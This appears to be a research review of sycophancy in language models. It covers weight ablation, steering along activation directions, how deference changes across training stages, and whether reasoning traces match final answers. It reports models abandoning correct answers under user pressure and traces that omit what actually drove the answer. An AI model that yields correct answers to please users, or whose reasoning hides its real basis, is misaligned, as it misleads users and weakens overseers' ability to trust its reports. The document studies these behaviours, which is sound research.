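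A null result like this would be uninformative if the models had ignored the instructions. To check whether they had, the model also had to choose between two words when it gave its factual answer. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4 points, so RELAY was the better choice only if the user would receive the reply. In other versions, SAFE was better for both audiences, so a model could not succeed just by choosing RELAY whenever the user was present. Separate questions checked whether the model understood who would read its reply.

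The result counts against the view that the model chooses what to tell the user to win approval, because such a model should have given the grader the correct answer. It is also some evidence against the output-only claim, because deference had supposedly left the correct answer intact, yet the model still did not give it when the user was no longer the listener.

But a trained habit of deferring need not depend on whether the user will see the reply. If training has taught a model to endorse whatever follows "I believe the answer is", a separate component could do this in either case. Both conditions in the test also told the model that approval earned nothing, which may have weakened any motive to please even when the user would see the reply. A third condition, in which the user's rating determined the score, would show whether the models respond to such a motive at all.

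### Removing weights chosen for sycophancy

To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues turned to two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and collected 512 replies from each in which it had given way to a user. Half followed a wrong suggestion and half followed plain doubt. For each weight *w*, they estimated what would happen if they set it to zero:

predicted change in loss = −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

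The loss ℓ is high when the model assigns a reply a low probability. If a weight's value, averaged over the sycophantic replies, is large and positive, removing that weight should make such replies less likely. The researchers protected the weights most important for neutral questions and general instructions, ranked the rest by this value, and set the top 1,000 to zero, out of billions in the model.

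On new questions, Llama's flip rate fell from 57% to 38% and Qwen's from 51% to 29%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same matrices made almost no difference. Most scores on general tasks changed by no more than a few points. Both models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost their general ability to use context.

The selection had involved no outside sources and no correct suggestions. The table shows how far different claims moved the models' log-odds toward the claim, before and after the change.

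| | Llama, user | Llama, reliable source | Qwen, user | Qwen, reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer suggested to a model that was wrong | 5.9 → 3.0 | 6.1 → 2.9 | 19.1 → 13.3 | 24.9 → 18.7 |
| Wrong answer suggested to a model that was right | 5.6 → 3.6 | 6.5 → 3.9 | 16.4 → 9.4 | 25.0 → 15.9 |
| Doubt about a wrong answer | 1.6 → 1.3 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 11.7 → 7.6 | 17.2 → 11.3 |
| Doubt about a right answer | 3.3 → 3.0 | 4.2 → 3.7 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 22.6 → 13.4 |

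Removing the weights made both models less responsive to warranted correction. Llama lost about half its response to correct suggestions but only 35% to 40% of its response to wrong ones, so the harm outweighed the benefit. Qwen lost somewhat more of its response to wrong suggestions than to correct ones. If the weights belonged to a process that responds specifically to the user, removing them should have affected responses to users much more than responses to reliable sources, but it didn't in either model.

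The same intervention did not consistently reduce other forms of sycophancy. For example, the models gave overly positive feedback on people's arguments and poems more often in some tests and less often in others. If the 1,000 weights had supported a general tendency to seek approval, the intervention should have reduced this flattery too.

In Llama, these weights may mainly make an option more likely because the prompt has endorsed it, rather than weigh evidence. Removing them greatly weakened the effect of a suggestion but reduced the effect of doubt by only 11% to 17%. Two findings by Gupta and colleagues also suggest this. An irrelevant fact about a wrong option, which is not evidence, works through largely the same heads as a user's opinion, and Gemma-2-2B usually took the suggestion of a user who admitted to knowing nothing. Sensitivity to whatever the prompt makes prominent would also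 link sycophancy to useful correction, without the model assessing who is speaking.

Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinion in any prompt. Of the 1,000 weights chosen this way, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama were also among those chosen for sycophancy. Weights chosen for recalling facts overlapped with the sycophancy set by about 1%. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples recovered 70% of the weights in Qwen and 85% in Llama, so sampling noise explains only part of the mismatch between the sycophancy and source sets. More than half of the weights reliably selected for sycophancy were not selected for updating on sources.

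The overlap is therefore strong evidence for a shared part, and it suggests that another part is not shared. The unshared part might respond to the user as someone to please, or just to the grammar of "I believe". Half the sycophancy examples also used doubt and half the conversations had a second turn, but the source-based set was balanced over similar conditions, so the format is unlikely to explain everything.

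### Claimed expertise and the word "I"

A model that weighs the user's word as evidence should agree with experts more often than with beginners. Wang and colleagues found almost no such effect in seven models of about 7 billion parameters. Users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts in the subject before stating a wrong answer, and the level changed the agreement rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Grammatical person had a larger effect. Agreement was 13.6 points higher on average when the user described these credentials in the first person ("I believe") than when the prompt gave them to someone else ("they believe").

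This result is difficult for the updating account. The stated expertise was the same in both versions, so the models should have given the evidence about equal weight. They responded to a difference that mainly identifies the speaker as the user, but not to one that bears on reliability.

Joswin and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy on medical questions depended strongly on the rank of the person giving a hint. When a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The fall was smaller at each lower rank, and the same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect. (They say the models had first answered these questions correctly, which implies a baseline of 100%, but they report a baseline of roughly 60%.) The hints differed only in the person's rank, so the models must have used the rank.

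Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of model cannot explain the disagreement. Joswin and colleagues put the hint after the question and attributed it to a third party, while Wang and colleagues put the opinion first and usually attributed it to the user. A model might weight a third party's claim by that person's credentials but give the user's claim a fixed weight. But when Wang and colleagues varied the level of expertise in third-person prompts, the model's internal representations of the levels still lay close together, so grammatical person is probably not the only reason for the disagreement. Testing both grammatical persons in both positions, with the same medical ranks, would settle what causes it.

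Wang and colleagues explain their result by arguing that the models do not represent expertise internally. When they projected the activations onto the main dimensions of variation, the three levels of stated expertise overlapped, and prompts without a self-description lay far away. But adding a self-description changes a prompt much more than changing the level it states, so that larger difference could easily dominate the projection and hide any difference between the levels. A probe trained to tell beginners from experts would be a better test.

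Other evidence suggests that a source's apparent expertise does influence models. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* found that models with at least 24 billion parameters gave in more often when the user seemed more expert. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that misleading endorsements became more persuasive as the endorser's stated expertise rose. Larger or newer models may therefore be more sensitive to the source of a claim. However, Shapira and colleagues found that an unsupported claim influenced frontier models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

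That remaining preference for the user could still reflect a difference in evidence. "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was B" suggests that the user was unsure and may not agree, while "I believe the answer is B" reports the user's own conclusion. A prompt could control for reliability by stating that the user and a stranger had each been right on half of similar questions. If the model still followed the user more often, reliability could not explain the difference.

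### Separate directions for users and sources

Kumar and Chopra provide the main evidence from model activations against a single process. They compared activations on a prompt with no endorsement to activations when a verified source endorsed a wrong answer, which gave one direction, and to activations when a user endorsed the same answer, which gave another. They then removed each direction while the model answered both kinds of endorsed prompt. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often three models followed the wrong answer.

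| | Source direction removed: follows source | Source direction removed: follows user | User direction removed: follows source | User direction removed: follows user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −69.6 | −16.8 | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −77.5 | +8.4 | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −64.3 | −37.2 | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen and GPT-OSS, removing the user direction mainly affected agreement with the user, and removing the source direction mainly affected agreement with sources. The separation was less clear in OLMo, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. In a fourth model, OLMo-2, removing a direction for the general assistant persona reduced agreement with sources just as much as removing the source direction did, so Kumar and Chopra exclude that model from their causal claim.

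The two directions were nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.99, so the small difference between them must matter a great deal. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both contain a large shared part that registers an endorsement and a small part that depends on who made it. In support of this, adding a direction derived only from source endorsements raised the share of conversations in which GPT-OSS gave way to persistent users from 39% to 91%. The 91% figure comes from the most effective setting they tried, and the increases in both OLMo models were small enough to be chance.

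They also isolated the difference between the two cues and shifted the models' activations along it, without changing the prompt's wording. Shifting the activations for a source's claim towards the user signal closed 55% to 61% of the gap in how readily the models followed the two kinds of claim. Shifting them the other way for a user's claim made the models follow it more. The models therefore represent something about who a claim is attributed to and use it when they answer.

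A model that weighs testimony would need such a signal, since it must represent who is speaking to give a verified source more weight than a user. The experiment rules out a process that treats all endorsements alike, but a single update could take both the endorsement and the speaker as inputs. The prompt also described one speaker as "a verified expert source" and the other only as "the user", so the signal could represent reliability, the user's identity or a mixture of the two. Repeating the shift with a user and a stranger who have the same stated track record would show whether any of the signal is specific to the user.

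## Whether post-training adds a separate step of deference

Proponents of the two-pathway hypothesis often say that pretraining on ordinary text gives the model its knowledge, and that later training on human preferences teaches it to please the user. If so, base models, which have only been pretrained, should rarely defer to the user. Preference training should then add a component that produces deference and leave the knowledge from pretraining unchanged.

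The idea that preference training causes sycophancy comes largely from Sharma and colleagues. They analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared, and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful replies. When the researchers optimised replies to score highly with the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Preference data can therefore reward sycophancy, but the five assistants in the study had all finished training, so the results could not show whether sycophancy was there before preference training began.

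### Deference at each stage of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers release a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written replies to instructions. Preference training then teaches it to favour the better of two replies. OLMo-3-7B and Tülu-3-8B also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

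In half the trials of the factual test, a user rejected the model's correct answer to a maths or medical question and named a wrong one, sometimes with an invented citation. In the other half, the user made the wrong claim before the question. In the opinion test, the user described their views and the model chose between two positions, so a model that ignored those views would agree with the user about 50% of the time. The table shows the results in percent.

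| | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned, SmolLM3-3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Correct answers abandoned, OLMo-3-7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Correct answers abandoned, Tülu-3-8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreement with opinions, SmolLM3-3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Agreement with opinions, OLMo-3-7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
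| Agreement with opinions, Tülu-3-8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

A third benchmark measured flattery in personal advice. Preference training raised the score in only four of all nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. For these three small models, this is strong evidence that deference does not first appear in preference training. Deference might still come from preference training indirectly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because larger models that have had preference training write many of the replies used in fine-tuning.

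The high factual rates in base models should be interpreted more cautiously. The follow-up prompt for base models ended with the words "Revised Answer:", which invites a change, while the prompt for tuned models had no such label. The test also did not measure how often base models change their answers after a neutral second turn.

The drop in the factual rate during supervised fine-tuning also combines two opposite changes. All three models became less likely to abandon correct answers in maths and more likely to abandon them in medicine. In Tülu, the maths rate fell from 54.6% to 27.6%, while the medical rate rose from 61.2% to 79.6%. The overall rate fell partly because the mix of questions changed. Only questions that the model first answered correctly count, and the published rates imply that maths supplied about a third of these before fine-tuning and 55% afterwards. If fine-tuning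 had added a general habit of deferring, the rate should have risen in both subjects.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They derived a direction from the difference in a model's activations between agreeing and disagreeing with a user's opinion. Steering along this direction raised a judge's sycophancy rating by about 27 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and Tülu and by 7 in OLMo. They then measured how far each training example's activations lay along the direction. On average, fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same in SmolLM3, preference data scored higher in OLMo, and fine-tuning data scored higher in Tülu. Because the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, they conclude that fine-tuning exposes models to more sycophancy than preference training does.

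This is weaker evidence than the benchmark results. In OLMo and Tülu, the highest-scoring datasets consist of maths problems about named people, such as a farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows, and the replies just work through the sums. The direction therefore seems to pick up something other than deference. The averages also don't reflect how preference training works. It makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, so anything the two replies share largely cancels out. In all three model families, the chosen replies scored higher than the rejected ones, so the preference data did favour this direction.

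### Base models under pressure

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) gave models a short account of a moral situation and a verdict presented as the assistant's own. They then compared the effect of an opposing opinion with that of an irrelevant remark, which served as the missing neutral turn. At the end of OLMo-3-7B's first stage of pretraining, the model abandoned the verdict 46% of the time after the irrelevant remark. An opposing opinion raised this rate by 24 percentage points.

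That effect rose to 59 points within 2,000 training steps when OLMo's developers added data containing instructions to a late phase of pretraining. In Apertus-8B, the effect was only 10 points in the base model and rose to 27 with supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 model lineages, the effect typically rose or fell by 11 points between the base and final models. Deference usually appears before post-training, but a modern base model may already have learned from conversations and instructions, so its deference does not show that ordinary text is enough to produce it.

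Whether models defer before post-training also depends on the type of pressure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a claim about the answer, every base model shifted towards it, more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. When a user only objected to an answer the model had given, base models largely kept it, while every post-trained checkpoint gave way more often than its base. Chen and colleagues had found that largely different attention heads carry stated opinions and content-free doubt. Models' responses to these two kinds of pressure may also have different origins in training.

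Other measurements of base models make that conclusion less secure. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, used nearly the same objection and found that base models abandoned 2% (Gemma-2-2B), 48% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 58% (Gemma-2-9B) of their correct answers. Both studies tested the Llama base model, so the choice of model cannot explain the whole disagreement. Differences in how the studies present a conversation to a model that has only learned to continue text could explain it.

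### Recognising that someone is listening

Post-training might also connect abilities that the base model already has. Sun, Jun and their co-authors, who are not the team that studied persuasive passages, propose that it connects deference to addressivity, the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's term for the quality of being directed at someone. Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that replies to a person.

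To find features that track this difference, they compared pairs of inputs with the same content. In one pair, the model was told either to converse or to continue the text. In another, the wording was either first-person or third-person. They then removed the resulting directions from the models. In most cases, both base and post-trained models became worse at working out whom a speaker in a group conversation was addressing. The two kinds of model had been about equally good at this beforehand, so recognizing an addressee does not depend on post-training.

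Strengthening or weakening these features changed sycophancy much more consistently in the post-trained models than in the base models. In Gemma-2-9B, sycophancy changed significantly in the expected direction in 58 of 60 tests on the post-trained version and 0 of 32 on the base version. In Llama-3.1-8B, it did so in 54 of 60 and 4 of 32.

However, most of those tests measured flattery or changes of opinion, and only 6 of each 60 measured reversals of correct answers. The contrast is less clear for reversals. Strengthening or weakening the conversation feature moved the post-trained Llama's flip rate between 67% and 75%, and its base model's between 29% and 52%. The base model did respond to steering, but erratically, as steering along the first-person feature raised its flip rate in both directions.

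A fairer comparison uses the same feature, taken from the base model, in both versions. Strengthening it made the post-trained Gemma-2-9B agree with a user's wrong answer 36 percentage points more often, and the base model 3 points more often. In Llama, the same intervention changed the agreement rate by less than half a point in either version, although it raised the post-trained model's score for agreeing over disagreeing by 1.8 logits. For Gemma, this is good evidence that post-training created or strengthened a link between recognising an addressee and agreeing with them. The link could contribute to a separate decision to defer, or it could give the user's answer more weight when the model chooses its own.

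Sun, Jun and colleagues then trained base models, replacing the usual label "user" with "John". Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 conversations raised Gemma-2-2B's flip rate from 2% to 63%, and preference training lowered it to 56%. Gemma-2-9B's rate changed little, from 58% to 59% after fine-tuning and 55% after preference training. Both models deferred about as much to people with other names as to John. The rise in the smaller model's flip rate therefore did not require preference training and was not specific to the label used in training.

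### What training leaves in place

The claim that knowledge survives post-training has better support than the earlier parts of the supposed history. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that post-training does not change where models store facts, although it adapts how they represent those facts and adds some new representations. The direction for truthfulness is very similar before and after post-training, and the base model's direction can be used to steer the post-trained model. The direction for refusing a request differs between the two models and transfers only to a limited extent. Refusal is therefore an example of how a model can represent a habit that depends more on post-training.

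Intact stored knowledge does not establish the output-only claim, however, because a user's opinion can still redirect the search for an answer.

Pandey offers more direct evidence by comparing error signals before and after training that changed how often models deferred. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share the same base weights but had different post-training. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, while the number of top heads shared by two rankings within each model fell only from 57 to 51 of 72. Pandey concludes that the circuit persists, but these counts do not show that the 51 heads are among the original 57.

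The error signal's influence did change. Removing the wrong-user direction from the residual stream raised agreement with wrong opinions by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. On the log-odds scale, which accounts for the different starting rates, the effect grew from about 0.4 to 2.5. The newer model's resistance seems to depend more on this direction, although removing it may also make it harder for the model to say no. Even without the direction, the newer model agreed with only about 30% of wrong opinions, compared with about 50% for the older one, so the new training must have changed something else too.

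Preference training can also increase sycophancy while leaving the overlap intact. It made Zephyr-7B 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral-7B, the model it was trained from, yet the correlation between the two rankings of heads stayed at 0.85. The overlap also exists before post-training. In an untuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two lists of 15 heads shared seven, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. This suggests that much of the mechanism for detecting errors forms during pretraining. It does not show when deference begins, because the rankings track the user's errors rather than the model's deference to them.

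In a controlled experiment, Pandey trained two models against sycophancy with 1,000 pairs of replies. The table also shows how well probes for mistaken users transferred to false statements.

| | Agreement with wrong opinions | Relative reduction | Probe transfer (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28% → 2% | 93% | 0.844 → 0.836 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% → 28% | 46% | 0.674 → 0.648 |

Pandey decided in advance to treat changes in transfer below 0.05 as negligible. Training on the same prompts with shuffled preferences left transfer almost unchanged.

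The two-pathway hypothesis predicts a stable signal if training acts on a later step, but almost any account would predict that the signal survives this training. Half the pairs rewarded the model for correcting a mistaken user and half for agreeing with a user who was right, so the model needed some way to tell these cases apart. Training also seems to have changed how Mistral used the signal. Removing the wrong-user direction increased the model's separation of true and false statements by 11% before training but reduced it by 18% afterwards.

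Ying and colleagues found a larger change when they compared base models with their chat versions. Probes trained on ordinary truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probe directions for ordinary truth and sycophantic lies also became less similar, and Qwen models showed the same pattern. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training reorganises how models represent truth, moving sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods.

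This counts against the idea that post-training leaves everything before the final decision untouched. A probe trained on sycophantic lies still detects them almost perfectly in the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter model, so the information is still present. But the chat model represents the difference in a way that ordinary truth probes mostly miss. It may have acquired a distinct representation of saying something false to suit a user. Or the user's opinion may now change more of what the model treats as true, leaving less of the ordinary signal of falsehood. Training truth probes on a base model and applying them, unchanged, to its chat version during sycophantic replies would help show whether the ordinary signal has weakened or only moved.

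Pandey's results do not contradict this. In the controlled experiment, Pandey made a small adjustment to models that had already been post-trained, whereas Ying and colleagues measured the effect of post-training as a whole.

### A new step or new weights for old parts

A large change in behaviour alongside a stable error signal has at least two explanations besides a change in a later deference step. Post-training could change how much weight the user's word carries in a single decision, as halving the pressure did in the one-score example. It could also make the model hold its own answers more firmly, as doubling the scores did. Yao and colleagues separate these two effects by measuring how far the model's answer leads the user's, in log-odds:

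push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

If post-training increases the lead but leaves the push from the user's claim unchanged, the model gives way less often. Yao and colleagues found that post-training makes models firmer and also rescales how much different sources influence them. So for claims that come with the question, post-training seems mainly to re-weight parts that pretraining has built.

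The case for a new step is stronger when a user rejects an answer and names another. Most of the post-trained models that Yao and colleagues tested gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. If the objection only reduced the original answer's lead over the alternative by a fixed amount, the models should have kept firmly held answers more often. A reduction larger than every lead could also produce equal rates, but only if the model gave up nearly all its answers. Yao and colleagues describe the behaviour as compliance with the disagreement. It resembles a separate rule for replying to objections, but the finding does not show whether the original answer remains intact while the model follows the rule.

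However, such a rule cannot apply equally to every question. Huang and Cai measured which questions each released model yielded on most, after allowing for how it behaved without pressure. Models from the same base did not yield on much the same questions, although they should have if post-training added one uniform step to their shared knowledge. For Tülu-3-8B, using the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting these questions, while using another model trained from the same base removed only 19%. Base models predicted little of the pattern in most lineages, even when they already deferred a great deal. Preference training may therefore affect which answers a model gives up more than how much it defers.

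## What written reasoning shows about knowing and yielding

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or trace, before giving a final answer. If the two-pathway hypothesis is right, the trace might reach the correct answer while the final reply gives the user's incorrect answer. Under pressure, these models show three patterns.

- The reasoning is right but the answer defers. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, give an example in which Qwen3-32B has said where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and the user asks, "Are you sure?" The trace ends with "The answer is C", which is correct, but the reply gives D.
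- The reasoning itself bends towards the user's view. In an example from *Sycophantic Anchors*, a user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are the most common events at the edges of tectonic plates. The trace cites the tsunami as a reason for "leaning towards" that answer. The correct one is earthquakes and volcanoes.
- The reasoning resists. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, used logic puzzles in which a user might insist, wrongly, that the Dane owns the dog. Models that kept the correct answer often quoted the clue that ruled out the user's.

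### How often the reasoning and the answer part ways

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) scored the reasoning and the answer separately. They tested five multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on clock faces, pathology images, mathematics problems with diagrams and questions about racial stereotypes. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly without pressure. The user then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways, either with the question or in a second turn after the model had answered. The table shows how often the models adopted the user's answer, as a percentage averaged over all five.

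| Pressure | Wording before the wrong answer | With the question | In a second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | "The answer is" | 57.9 | 51.7 |
| Authority | "As an expert in this field, I can confirm the answer is" | 45.1 | 34.8 |
| Social | "Everyone I have consulted agrees the answer is" | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Belief | "I believe the correct answer is" | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| Conviction | "I am absolutely convinced the answer is" | 24.0 | 23.8 |

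The bare statement had the largest effect, although it is the only wording that mentions no person. A model could easily read it as part of the question. This result is easier to explain if the model gives weight to whatever the prompt supplies than if it yields to please the user. The exact words also matter, since four versions of the bare statement produced rates from 47% to 68% on a subset of the questions.

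Sycophancy was most common on the yes-or-no questions about pathology images. In the second-turn test, the judges found Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning sycophantic in 96% of these cases. But without pressure, the five models answered only about 53% to 66% of these questions correctly, and guessing would give about 50%. A model that knows 20 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest gets about 60 right, 40 of them by luck. So many of the correct answers the models abandoned here were probably guesses.

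The models' written reasoning rarely conflicted with their final answers. No model followed sound reasoning with the user's answer in more than 0.5% of its replies, or sycophantic reasoning with the correct answer in more than 3.3%. When a model adopted the user's answer, its reasoning was almost always sycophantic.

The scoring method probably makes this agreement look closer than it is. The judges were language models that saw the trace and the final answer together and scored both in one response, so a sycophantic answer could easily influence how they scored the reasoning. Three human annotators largely agreed with the judges, but the annotators also saw both. The scoring rules also count a trace as sycophantic if it reaches the correct answer and then switches to the user's without new evidence. This classes the trace as bent reasoning, even though it is close to what the two-pathway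 hypothesis predicts.

Li, Krishnan and Padman found many more mismatches. They challenged Qwen3-32B eight times on each question and examined the first reply in which a correct answer became wrong. Their judge read only the reasoning trace, without the question or the correct answer. The trace still ended on the correct answer in 51% of 67 such replies on a set of general-knowledge questions, and in 50% of 40 on MMLU-Pro. With the separate reasoning stage switched off, the shares were 13% and 15%. GPT-4o, as a second judge, confirmed 86 of 100 mismatches, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one.

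They conclude that the reasoning stage creates the gap between what the model works out and what it answers, but the counts suggest that reasoning mainly prevented flips in which the working itself went wrong. On the general-knowledge questions, switching reasoning on reduced first flips from 179 to 67. Flips in which the working still ended on the correct answer rose only from about 23 to 34, while all other flips fell from about 156 to 33. Mismatches between working and answer therefore made up a larger share of a much smaller total.

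It is also unclear how much of the mismatch comes from pressure. Immediately after the trace in these cases, the model gave the correct letter an average probability of 0.82. Li, Krishnan and Padman infer that something then overrides the correct answer, and suggest attention to a wrong letter named by the user. That can't explain the tonsil example, where the user named no letter. Chance could account for some cases. If the model samples its output at random, it will give a different answer about one time in five when the correct one has a probability of 0.82, and eight challenges give eight chances for that to happen. Asking the same question eight times without pushback would show how many mismatches occur anyway.

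### Where a trace turns towards the user

*Sycophantic Anchors* looks for the sentence that commits a model to the user's answer. It tested four reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on science questions from ARC. A question counted only if the model answered it correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. In the pressured version, the user talked about a personal worry or experience, then asked the question and suggested a wrong answer.

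At the end of every sentence in the trace, the researchers had the model continue from that point 20 times and recorded how many continuations reached the correct answer. The importance of sentence *k* is

importance(*k*) = accuracy before sentence *k* − accuracy after sentence *k*

If 16 of 20 continuations are correct before a sentence and 4 of 20 after it, its importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor, and one with −0.5 or less is a correct-reasoning anchor. In the largest model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, 87% of the 101 sycophantic traces contained a strong anchor, compared with 13% of the 408 correct ones.

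In the tectonic-plates example, the correct answer was about 220 times as probable as the user's just before the sentence about the tsunami. Just after that sentence, the user's answer was about 11 times as probable as the correct one. After the next sentence, which describes earthquakes and volcanoes as "definitely related", the two answers were roughly equally probable.

The paper does not report how often the correct answer leads before an anchor. Most sycophantic anchors come 5% to 15% of the way through the trace, which is within the first three sentences of a 20-sentence trace. The model therefore has little room to write out a full solution first, although the correct answer could lead before the model writes it down.

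The number of anchors fits poorly with the idea that the model commits to an answer at a single moment. The paper reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors in the Llama-based model, or about ten for every trace that contains an anchor of either kind. Each sycophantic anchor lowers accuracy by at least 50 percentage points, so accuracy would have to recover repeatedly between them. The model may have switched back and forth between answers, or scoring errors may have produced some of the swings, since the same small model judged its own continuations.

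The paper also argues that the prompt does not determine the outcome. Linear probes for sycophancy were 55% to 68% accurate at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% accurate at the anchor, compared with 50% for guessing. The rise was clear in the Llama-based model, from 55% to 73%. In the smallest model, accuracy rose only from 68% to 77%, so about two-thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing was present before the reasoning began.

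*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* supports a mixture of the two. Its tuned-lens readings leaned towards the suggested answer before the models wrote their first word, then moved further towards it or away from it as they reasoned. In sycophantic traces on factual questions, the most common fault was inconsistency, where the text supported another answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded with the suggested one. A researcher could classify such a case as distorted reasoning or as correct reasoning followed by a deferential answer, depending on where they decide the reasoning ends.

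### When reasoning protects the answer

Written reasoning usually makes models less likely to give up a correct answer for a user's suggestion. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 51% of its initially correct answers without written reasoning and 25% with it. Qwen2.5-7B's share fell from 38% to 8%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 8% to 17%.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found a much stronger effect in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. A user pushed a wrong answer for three turns on logic puzzles and systems of equations. At maximum reasoning effort, neither model ended on the user's answer in any of 1,196 conversations. With reasoning off, Claude ended on it in 19.2% of the harder puzzles and GPT in 12.5%. Claude's improvement is smaller than these figures suggest because some of its longest replies exceeded the length limit and were left out of the results. Among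 conversations completed in both settings, the rate at which Claude ended on the user's answer fell by 7.8 percentage points.

Much of the benefit of reasoning seems to come from finding the correct answer. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98% of hard puzzles before any pushback, up from 24% without it. Across the eight models tested with reasoning off, the user's answer prevailed in 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles that the model could not reliably solve, compared with 3.5% of those about puzzles it could.

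These results are evidence against a deference step that doesn't depend on confidence, because such a step should have left some reversals at maximum effort. They are consistent with both a single decision and a separate step that depends on confidence, as was the earlier link between confidence and deference in Llama-3.3-70B. Puzzles are also unusually easy to check once solved. On personal choices, which have no correct answer to check, GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed the user's preference about 90% of the time with or without reasoning.

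Reasoning offers less protection in some other models. In an earlier study, *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged nine frontier reasoning models eight times on each question. Eight models held their answers better than GPT-4o, an older model without a reasoning stage. Claude 4.5 did not, although it had the highest initial accuracy, at 95%. It gave a wrong answer at some point on 52% of the questions it had first answered correctly, compared with 5% for GPT-OSS-120B. High accuracy evidently does not guarantee resistance to challenges, although a single decision, rather than separate pathways, could also produce this difference.

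### What a trace can leave out

All of this evidence depends on what the model writes, and a trace need not report what determined the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models questions with misleading hints, including wrong answers endorsed by a professor. Among 2,037 replies that followed the professor, 59% used a word such as "professor" or "expert" in both the trace and the answer, 39% used one only in the trace, and 2% used one in neither. Across all six kinds of hint, 12% of the replies that followed the hint contained none of the relevant keywords.

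Even these figures may overstate how much the models disclosed, because a model can mention the professor, and so match a keyword, without reporting the professor's influence. Models can also resist a suggestion without mentioning it. When reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, the trace most often ignored the suggestion.

Islam and colleagues tested whether the trace affects the answer. They took questions on which a model had adopted the user's answer under all five kinds of pressure, and replaced its trace with the correct one it had written without pressure. The user's claim stayed in the prompt, and the model wrote only a new final answer. This corrected 79% of the answers on the mathematics problems but only 31% on the pathology questions.

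The mathematics result shows that a reasoning trace can determine the answer, although the model may only have copied the trace's conclusion. In the pathology test, most answers stayed wrong, deferring to the user even after the experimenters inserted a correct trace. But that trace never addressed the user's claim, so the model still had to respond to the claim when it wrote the answer.

A natural mismatch between the trace and the final reply is also ambiguous. The model computes its final reply from the whole conversation, including the user's objection and the trace, so the reply can contradict the trace without a separate process for withholding answers. The trace may also just copy the correct answer from the model's first reply. The order in which answers appear in the text therefore can't replace measurements of when they form inside the model.

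A trace that argues for the wrong answer also does not prove that the model never represented the correct one, because activations can contain information that the words do not. In the Llama-based model from *Sycophantic Anchors*, a probe on the activations identified anchor sentences, which change the outcome, with 92% accuracy, compared with 77% for a text-only classifier. In Falcon-H1R-7B, which has a different architecture, the text-only classifier did better, at 76% against 67%. These results do not show that either method can find the correct answer when the trace argues for the wrong one.
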